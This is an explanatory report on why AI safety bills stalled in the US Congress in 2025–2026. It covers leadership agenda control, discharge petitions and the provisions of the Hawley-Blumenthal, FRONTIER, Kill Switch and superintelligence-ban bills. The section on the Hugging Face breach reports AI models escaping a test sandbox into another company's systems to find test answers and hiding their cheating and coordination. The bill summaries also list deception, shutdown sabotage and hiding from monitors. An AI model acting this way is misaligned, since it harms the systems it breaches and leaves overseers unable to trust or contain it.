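# Support for AI safety legislation among members of Congress, and the reluctance of party leaders

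## How Congress decides which bills get a vote

In 2025 and 2026 members of the United States Congress, often a Republican and a Democrat working together, wrote bills that would require developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to test them, submit to audits or keep a way to shut them down. Few of these bills reached a vote. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, and in mid-September 2026 they wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote on it, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November election. He then cancelled the last day's votes, so the recess began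 a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

This evidence suggests that ordinary members want a law and their leaders will not let them vote on one. It is less clear whether this is true of Congress in general. In the same week, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating an AI bill of his own, and the senator who blocked a different AI bill on the Senate floor held no party leadership post. Determining who is holding a bill back requires knowing who has the power to do so.

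### Members, leaders and AI safety action

AI safety action means federal measures meant to reduce the risk of severe harm from the most capable AI systems: testing, audits, incident reports, shutdown powers and limits on development. These systems are usually called frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and each bill sets its own legal threshold for them. The term excludes bills on child safety, data centres or the export of AI chips. A member can support any of those bills and still want no new rules for frontier developers.

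The party leaders are the Speaker, the majority and minority leaders, the whips (who count and gather votes), and the chairs and vice chairs of each party's caucus or conference, which includes all the party's members in a chamber. Rank-and-file members hold none of these posts and do not chair a committee. Committee chairs are a separate group because they have great power over bills in their field but much less over what happens on the floor.

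Republicans control both chambers of the 119th Congress, which runs from January 2025 to 3 January 2027. In the House, Johnson is Speaker and Steve Scalise is majority leader, both from Louisiana, and Hakeem Jeffries of New York is minority leader. In the Senate, Thune, of South Dakota, is majority leader, John Barrasso of Wyoming is majority whip and Chuck Schumer of New York is minority leader. Ted Lieu of California, vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, is an exception to party leaders' reluctance on AI safety legislation. He co-authored a bill that would require powerful models to have a "kill switch".

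### From introduction to the president's desk

Any member can introduce a bill, and no one can stop them. The sponsor often first circulates a "Dear Colleague" letter to recruit cosponsors, members who formally add their names. A bill expires with the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, so any bill still pending on 3 January 2027 lapses and its sponsors must start again. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes these rules and most of those that follow in its *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

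The next step is referral to committee. In the House, the Speaker, on the parliamentarian's advice, sends a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, while the Senate usually sends it only to the committee whose subject predominates. A broad bill can therefore stall in several committees at once in the House, and sponsors draft with this in mind. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that they split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules for the largest models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy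 and Commerce Committee. By 17 September, none of the eleven had reached the House floor, and Obernolte was still hoping for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act.

A committee receives far more bills than it can work on, and its chair chooses among them. The chair may hold a hearing, but the rules don't require one. The most important step is the markup, the meeting at which the committee amends a bill and votes on whether to report it to the full chamber. A chair who dislikes a bill can stop it by leaving it off the schedule. But a chair may also leave off a bill they don't oppose, because committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority for the bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, gave a similar reason in September 2026. He said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that his committee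 was working on a possible AI markup, and that the question was whether the two parties could agree.

A bill reported by a committee goes onto a calendar, where many bills stay until they expire. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills come off it. Most bills that reach the floor do so under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars amendments, and requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. For most other bills, the Rules Committee writes a special rule, a resolution that sets the length of debate and the amendments members may offer. The House can then adopt the rule and pass the bill, each by majority vote. The Rules Committee has nine members from the majority party and four from the minority, and it generally acts on behalf of the majority leadership. So a Speaker who doesn't want a vote on a bill can decline to schedule one. Political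 scientists call the power to decide which bills reach a vote "agenda control", and they call it "negative agenda control" when leaders use it to keep a bill from the floor.

The Senate's majority leader has weaker tools. He can ask for unanimous consent to take up a bill, but a single objection defeats the request. He can also move to proceed to the bill, but opponents may then debate without limit. Ending the debate requires cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the chamber votes on it two session days later, and three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 of 100, must agree. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before a final vote, which needs only a simple majority. Because this process uses up floor time, a leader has a reason to pass over even a bill with 60 supporters. Senators prefer to do business by consent, and a senator who warns the leader of an objection in advance has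 placed a hold.

On 16 September 2026, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a quick route that a single objection can block. The bill would require a kill switch controlled by the companies, not the government. Kennedy had said in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that an AI bill was certainly impossible before the election and probably impossible in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He also said his own idea seemed the only doable one in the near term. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which blocked the bill without any party leader having to object. According to *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026), Paul argued that the open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical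 software, and he offered a bipartisan study committee instead. Kennedy rejected the offer as a further delay.

Both chambers must then pass the same text, either by sending amendments back and forth or through a conference committee of members from each. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does neither, it becomes law, except in some cases where Congress has adjourned, which is a risk for bills finished in late December. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, but it seldom succeeds, so it usually has to accommodate the president earlier. In September 2026 Donald Trump said that existing powers over AI companies were adequate. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) noted that this suggested he would not sign new rules. Such a veto threat can stop a bill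 months before it would reach him, because leaders have little reason to use floor time and make members take a hard vote on a bill they expect to fail.

### Ways round a refusal

The discharge petition is the House's one procedure for overruling its leaders outright. The Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026) sets out the steps. Once a bill has been in committee for 30 legislative days (roughly, days on which the House meets), any member may file a petition. If 218 members sign, a majority of the full House, the motion to discharge the committee waits on a calendar for seven more legislative days. A signer may then announce that they intend to offer the motion, and the Speaker must schedule it within two legislative days. The committee can make the petition moot by reporting the bill. Partly for this reason, members now tend to file the petition on a special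 rule for the bill instead, which also lets them write the terms of debate.

Discharge petitions are hard by design. The House clerk publishes the signers' names, so a majority-party member who signs publicly defies the leadership. Even so, more petitions are reaching 218 signatures. Two did so in 2023 and 2024, and four did in 2025. By 11 November 2026 the total for the 119th Congress was eight, according to ABC Audio's *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026). All 214 Democrats signed the eighth, along with four Republicans who were leaving Congress. Only one of the four petitions from 2025 produced a statute, the first Epstein files act, and that measure came to the floor under suspension of the rules. Two others led the House to pass their bills, and one ended in a substitute arrangement.

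Members can also get a proposal past a committee that will not move it by attaching it to a must-pass bill, one that Congress expects to enact on schedule. The standard example is the annual defence authorisation act, or NDAA. This does not get the proposal past party leaders, who have a large say in the final text and also attach measures of their own. Late in 2025 House Republicans considered putting a ban on state AI laws into the NDAA, but they backed off after Thune called the idea controversial, as Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium* reported. A year later members of both parties wanted the next NDAA to include limits on AI chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Johnson and Jeffries both voiced support. Johnson's support for legally binding limits on chips came two months after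 he said that AI developers could regulate themselves.

The ban on state laws was a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Preemption can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further than the federal rule, or a floor, which lets them be stricter. Obernolte and Trahan's proposal began as a ceiling. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban, it would have stopped states from regulating how developers build AI models, but not how people use them. By late November 2026 Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act into a floor that would displace only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not signed on. A coalition of advocacy groups had asked Thune and Schumer for a floor in a letter of 16 September that Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI 2026). Preemption complicates any count of who supports AI safety action, because a member may want federal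 testing rules but oppose a bill that displaces California's.

### What changes on 3 January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. By 3 December they had 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, and 260 House seats to 173. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* reported that the 260th came from a recount in Minnesota. The two undecided House races were Louisiana runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans were the favourites in both.

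Johnson and Thune control the agenda until the new Congress meets on 3 January. Jeffries is then in line to become Speaker if the House elects him. He could lose dozens of Democrats and still have the 218 votes to pass a bill, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). With 260 seats, he could lose up to 42. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December, so he is in line to become majority leader. Even if his whole party votes together, he will be four votes short of cloture. Democrats will chair every committee.

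Trump will still be president and can veto bills. With all members voting, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, or every Democrat plus 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Republicans will also become the party that needs a discharge petition to force a House vote over the Speaker's objection. If they win both runoffs they will have 175 seats, so a petition that all of them signed would still need 43 Democrats willing to defy their own Speaker.

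### Silence, delay and opposition

The absence of a vote does not by itself show what a leader wants, especially when the leader has taken no public position. Schumer, for instance, had not said by 1 December 2026 whether he favoured a joint House-Senate committee on AI, an idea that his defeated rival for the leadership had backed. Such silence can reflect hostility, indifference, a private negotiation or a wish not to split the party, and it is the weakest evidence of motive.

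A leader who delays accepts that Congress may or should act, but not yet, or not with the bill on offer. Thune said in September 2026 that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest AI risks without losing ground in the AI race. He was writing a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but was unsure it would advance. Barrasso saw nothing ready for a vote and mentioned the short time left. Jeffries was calling for immediate action, but WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, a report from the public broadcaster NPR, described his party as appearing content to wait until it had a majority. When a leader cites an election or a crowded calendar as the reason for delay, it becomes clear whether he meant it once that obstacle has passed.

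Opposition means saying that a measure should not become law. Johnson came closest to it among the congressional leaders that September, when he said that AI companies could police themselves and that a moratorium on development would make the country lose its edge over China. But most of the bills before Congress would not impose a moratorium, and a Speaker can reject a moratorium without ruling out audits.

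A bill may also go without a vote because too few members support it, not because leaders are reluctant. Roll Call found in September that no AI safety bill seemed to have a critical mass of support, and a leader who declines to schedule a losing vote is judging the members' views correctly. However, WYSO reported that leaders of both parties had responded with indifference to earlier AI proposals, including Obernolte and Trahan's, and a bill has a harder time gathering support when leaders ignore it.

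Some kinds of evidence show where members and leaders stand better than others. Bill texts and cosponsor lists identify members willing to attach their names to a proposal when no vote is near, which carries little risk, and a missing name proves nothing. Members who write to leaders to request a vote go further, because they are objecting to the schedule itself. Recorded votes commit members more firmly, but leaders choose most of what comes to a vote, so there are fewest votes on the bills they hold back. A majority-party member's signature on a discharge petition is probably the clearest sign that the member wants something more than the leadership does. Leaders' public statements can establish opposition or delay, and can be checked against what the leaders schedule, negotiate or add to the NDAA. Campaign money and opinion polls can suggest why a leader might hesitate but cannot establish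 that he did.

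## What the AI safety bills before Congress would do

Members of Congress who want action on AI safety have not united behind one bill. They put forward six main proposals between May 2025 and November 2026, and four of these would each put a different federal body in charge. So a party leader who schedules none of the bills may be blocking what a majority wants, or may face several smaller groups that each want something different.

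### Federal testing: the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI systems. The bill covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a rough measure of how capable the system is. It sets no minimum revenue for developers and would apply to them once they take steps to start a training run. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition of an advanced AI system, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

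Every covered developer would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data and weights (the numerical values that a model learns in training). The department would run classified tests, including attacks by "red teams", experts who try to make a system misbehave, to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers loss of control, deception of human operators, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Loss of control is also defined broadly, so a system would meet the definition just by departing from its operators' rules or working beyond the scope they intended.

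A developer that refused to take part could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no upper limit. A company that cooperated fully could still release a model that had tested badly, because the bill gives the department no power to block it. The department would report the results to the company and use them to advise Congress on a permanent system of oversight, with the first recommendation due within 360 days. It would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and could escape their control. The bill mentions nationalisation as one option.

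The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill does not require incidents to be reported and has no clause overriding state law. Hawley said in September 2026 that the Trump administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it", Roll Call reported.

### Audits and emergency orders: the FRONTIER Act

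Obernolte and Trahan's proposal is much longer and has changed twice. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have put binding duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix (2026) expected that threshold to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. On 23 July the two members introduced the safety part separately as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which sorts companies into three tiers.

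A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because a company must meet both financial tests, a laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

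All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model when they release it, including the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk made under their own safety framework. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

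Large developers would also have to register with the Commerce Department, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they had followed it. Every three months, they would send the department a summary of the risks from models they use internally, unless they and the department agreed on a different schedule.

A company could pass this kind of audit by writing a lax framework and following it. The bill therefore also requires very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge at least every six months whether the framework is good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a great deal to the reviewer's judgement. A developer would have 14 days to describe how it would respond to the reviewer's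 recommendations. The bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting them, although it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

Developers in every tier would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary. The June draft had allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Four kinds of event count:

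- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit it

The bill does not define loss of control, so the Commerce Department and the courts would have to work out what it means. Each violation of these reporting and audit duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue to enforce the rules.

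The strongest power in the bill belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary judgement, usually after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. Developers could demand a hearing and later go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful defiance could bring up to ten years in prison.

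This section would also limit the government by making its procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials who wanted to impose such a ban because of an imminent catastrophe would have to follow the bill's deadlines and hold hearings.

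### How the FRONTIER Act's treatment of state law changed

The June draft's three-year preemption would apply to state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Hendrix. Trahan's office told Saxena that these would include California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, and parts of the state's SB 942, which deals with marking AI-generated content. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption. He argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

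The July bill is narrower in subject but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. A training-data law like AB 2013 would probably survive, because the ban covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children from it and set rules for their own agencies. Despite the word "new," the sponsors aimed the clause at laws already on the books, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. Press accounts in September still said the preemption would last three years, but that limit appeared only in the draft.

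On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that replaced the ceiling on state rules with a floor, which states could exceed. She had not published bill text by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Her version would also expand incident reporting. Developers that let AI systems do most of the work of building new models (recursive self-improvement) would face extra disclosure and audit duties, as Lau and colleagues reported. Obernolte had promoted the July bill as a uniform national standard that would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations", but a floor would let state rules differ.

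### A power to shut systems down: the AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers the company operating that system if the company offers it to third parties, through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to revise the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year, and it could widen or narrow them. This gives the department much more discretion than either of the other two bills gives an agency.

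Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down altogether. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the department. Such an incident occurs when a system does any of these things outside structured testing:

- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through behaviour that its developer or operator did not intend
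- hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- escapes human control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend

Once the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could order the company to respond in proportion, from restricting some users to a full shutdown. Before issuing an order, it would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Breaking the rules could cost $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order $20 million a day. This power would apply only after an incident, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act on a danger that has not yet caused any harm.

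The bill would not displace state AI rules, though it would exempt what companies submit to the department from state open-records laws. It would go further than Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave companies in control of the switch. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair on 18 November, and he wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends.

### Whistleblowers and a second testing proposal

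Reporting rules depend on someone inside a company recognising an incident and telling the government. Before a model is released, the company's employees may be the only people who know about an incident. H.R. 3460, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, sponsored by Obernolte and cosponsored by Lieu, is meant to protect people who speak out about AI. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill went to the House Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025 and had not had a markup by 26 November 2026.

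This bill matters more because the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has no whistleblower protections, although the June draft had included them, according to Hendrix. Under H.R. 9925, anyone could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, but the bill would not stop an employer from firing an employee who did. On 27 April 2026, Lieu and Obernolte also introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, a broader package of more than 20 earlier proposals that includes support for AI whistleblowers. It had not had a markup by late November either.

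Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November 2026, as Lau and colleagues noted. The three agreed on a direction across party lines, but a committee cannot mark up an outline, and the hard choices about thresholds and penalties often come only with the legal text. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had already used the same name for a different Senate proposal, which he released in July as part of a wider AI framework. His version would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the testing and verification of models. It would also outlaw software meant to bypass their safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

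### A ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. They had not yet released its text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), but introduced it in both chambers later that month. The bill would permanently ban developing or releasing superintelligent AI. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules for reviewing models. MeriTalk described the regulator as a cabinet-level agency. The bill would also require the United States to seek international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

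The ban's sponsors define "superintelligence" more broadly than its common meaning of AI far beyond human ability. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists more criteria from the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. A regulator might conclude that some systems already on the market meet one or more of these criteria.

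The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has a similar concept, which covers systems that combine long autonomous operation, human-level performance across most domains, and the potential to modify themselves in ways that could defeat human control. It would make such systems a subject for study and recommendations to Congress, while the Sanders-Casar bill would make them illegal to build.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who cosponsored the ban, plans a separate bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, according to Crowell & Moring.

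### Which bills would reach the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one it had not released, had broken out of an isolated testing environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Axios reported that the models were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills, and that they tried to hide both their cheating and their coordination. Only the companies involved saw the breach happen, and it killed no one, so it is a good test of whether a bill covers the early signs of danger or only a disaster.

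The Kill Switch Act is the bill most closely associated with the breach, but it may not cover such an incident. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and Lieu said on 6 August that unauthorised hacks by advanced models were a reason to pass it that year. But the bill covers only incidents that take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said that the breach occurred during an internal evaluation. Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency power. The sponsors probably did not plan this result, since the published draft is dated 13 July, about a week before the disclosure.

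A lawyer for the government could argue the other way. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and models that have reached another company's servers have left that environment. But the bill also mentions "other structured testing", which it does not define or limit to controlled environments. OpenAI could reply that the test was still running and that looking for the answers was part of the test.

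The bill's limit to systems offered to third parties could also exclude the unreleased model. OpenAI could not rely on that limit for GPT-5.6 Sol if customers already had access to it at the time. The Department of Homeland Security could close the gap for unreleased models by revising the definition of a covered company or system. It could not remove the testing exclusion this way, because the bill gives it no power to change the definition of a covered incident. Congress would have to amend the bill, for instance by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

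The FRONTIER Act would very probably have required OpenAI to report the breach. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone was testing the model, and a company must state in its report whether the incident involved internal use. The bill's risk assessments and emergency orders also cover internal use, so OpenAI would seem to have a weak case if it argued that a model under test is not "made available or used" in commerce, as the bill requires. The rule on deceptive models might apply too, because it exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking.

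An emergency order would be harder to justify. The Commerce Secretary would need to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the breach caused far less harm than that. The Secretary could still decide that models capable of such a breach might soon do something much worse. For a company in the top tier, the Under Secretary could also order a special assessment after the incident without finding that a catastrophe was imminent.

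The duties in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill begin with training, so the Energy Department could have tested the unreleased model before the breach and might have found that it would go beyond its operators' instructions. The breach fits the bill's definition of loss of control, which has no exception for testing. However, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the breach to the department, and the department would have had no power to stop the internal evaluation.

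Sanders cited the attack when he announced his ban. If the pause had been in force before OpenAI developed these models, it should have prevented the breach by stopping their development. The models were also able to enter secured systems without authorisation, which is one of the criteria in the bill's definition of superintelligence. Whether that ability alone would make a model illegal depends on how the criteria combine.

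Unlike these bills, two other proposals focus on compensating the company whose systems the models entered. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Trahan wrote the CLAIM Act. Both bills would create grounds for suing the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring.

### Where the sponsors disagree

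The sharpest dispute is over state law, and it divides people who otherwise work together. Lieu and two other Democrats lead their party's House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. On the day Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, the commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that Lieu later said the commission spoke only for itself, and that he shared Trahan's sense of urgency but saw no real agreement behind her text. He does not oppose all preemption. In December 2025 he said federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a reasonable standard, but by November 2026 he was saying he would reject any bill that made the federal standard a ceiling.

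Trahan's November outline moves towards Lieu's position, but Lieu is still drafting his own testing, auditing and disclosure bill, also with a federal floor. Democrats may therefore begin the new Congress with two similar bills, and Obernolte may support neither. This is a problem for anyone hoping to pass a law while Trump is president, because a bill needs Republican votes to pass the Senate, and Obernolte is the House Republican who has done most of the work on the subject.

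The sponsors also disagree about which part of the government should be in charge. Trahan said in September that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than inside the national security apparatus. Hawley and Blumenthal want classified testing at the Energy Department, and Lieu and Moran want the Department of Homeland Security to have the shutdown power. These choices can conflict in law. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, unless another law expressly referred to the section creating that procedure. The Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. If Congress passed both as written, a company could argue that a Homeland Security order was unenforceable if it was based on a danger that had not yet occurred.

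Sanders and Casar differ from the rest over whether development should continue at all. Obernolte presents his bill as a way to keep the United States the global leader in AI, and Moran said when introducing the Kill Switch Act that AI is "going to keep advancing, and it should". Members who oppose a pause could still vote for every testing and audit bill, and those who want one could regard audits as too little or accept them as a first step.

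Disclosure and audits have broader support. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside auditing. He thought Congress could move quickly on them. The FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision and Lieu's planned bill all contain some version of these measures. For those three, at least, the main obstacle among the sponsors is disagreement over what should happen to state law.

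The table gives the main provisions and the latest known status of each proposal, up to 1 December 2026.

| Proposal and sponsors | Systems covered | Main duties or powers | Federal body and penalties | State law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training | Take part in federal tests; no release without taking part | Energy; at least $1 million a day | No clause | Introduced 29 September 2025; referred to Senate Commerce |
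| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act, Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | More than 10²⁶ calculations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Published frameworks, audits, incident reports in 72 hours, emergency orders | Commerce; up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order | Ceiling in three areas; Trahan's outline has a floor | Introduced 23 July 2026; referred to House Energy and Commerce, and to Science; Trahan reworking it |
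| H.R. 9917, AI Kill Switch Act, Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | More than $100 million in computing; offered to third parties; $500 million in revenue the previous year | Keep a shutdown capability; report incidents in 15 days; obey shutdown orders | Homeland Security; up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Displaces only open-records laws | Introduced 23 July 2026; in House Homeland Security |
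| SAFE AI Act, Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) and Beyer (D) | – | – | – | – | Outline released November 2026 |
| H.R. 3460, AI Whistleblower Protection Act, Obernolte (R), with Lieu (D) | – | Protection for whistleblowers | – | – | In House Education and Workforce since May 2025; no markup |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Sanders (I) and Casar (D) | Superintelligence; advanced AI during the pause | Permanent ban; pause until a regulator has set rules | New cabinet-level agency | – | Introduced in both chambers, September 2026 |

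## How many members are on record: cosponsors, letters, caucuses and surveys

Forcing a vote in the House takes 218 signatures, and ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes. The main AI safety bills had far fewer public supporters than that in 2026. By late November, at least 35 representatives, 8% of the House, had sponsored a safety proposal, signed a bipartisan appeal to House leaders for legislation, or joined a new caucus on AI safety. Many other representatives may be willing to vote for a safety bill, but there is little evidence about them, and much of it measures something other than support for such a bill.

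### Cosponsors of the main bills

Among the bills that would regulate frontier developers, Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 has had the most time to attract cosponsors. Blumenthal was the only one when Hawley introduced it in September 2025. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined them in March 2026, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). Legisletter's tracking page *S. 2938* still listed only those two cosponsors on 22 June, nearly nine months after the bill was introduced. Counting Hawley, three senators had signed on, or 3% of the chamber.

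Blackburn's support mattered more than an ordinary cosponsor's because she sits on the Commerce Committee, which has the bill, and chairs one of its subcommittees. Chemical Facility Security News said this might be enough to get the bill considered, though opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. The committee had taken no action by June. Blackburn was the only one of its 28 members who had cosponsored the bill, and Hawley is not on the committee.

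The FRONTIER Act started with more support. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it with four cosponsors: Republicans Erin Houchin of Indiana and Scott Franklin of Florida, and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the same six members, 1.4% of the House, on 9 September.

That count is a weaker guide to the bill's prospects than the Senate count is to those of S. 2938. The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, just before the summer break, so they had few working weeks to recruit cosponsors. The even split between the parties may also be deliberate. Sponsors who want to keep a bill bipartisan sometimes add cosponsors only in pairs, one from each party, which keeps the list short if one side has fewer volunteers. Hawley and Blumenthal had much more time and gained one cosponsor. But their count dates from June, before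 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and some senators may have changed their minds since.

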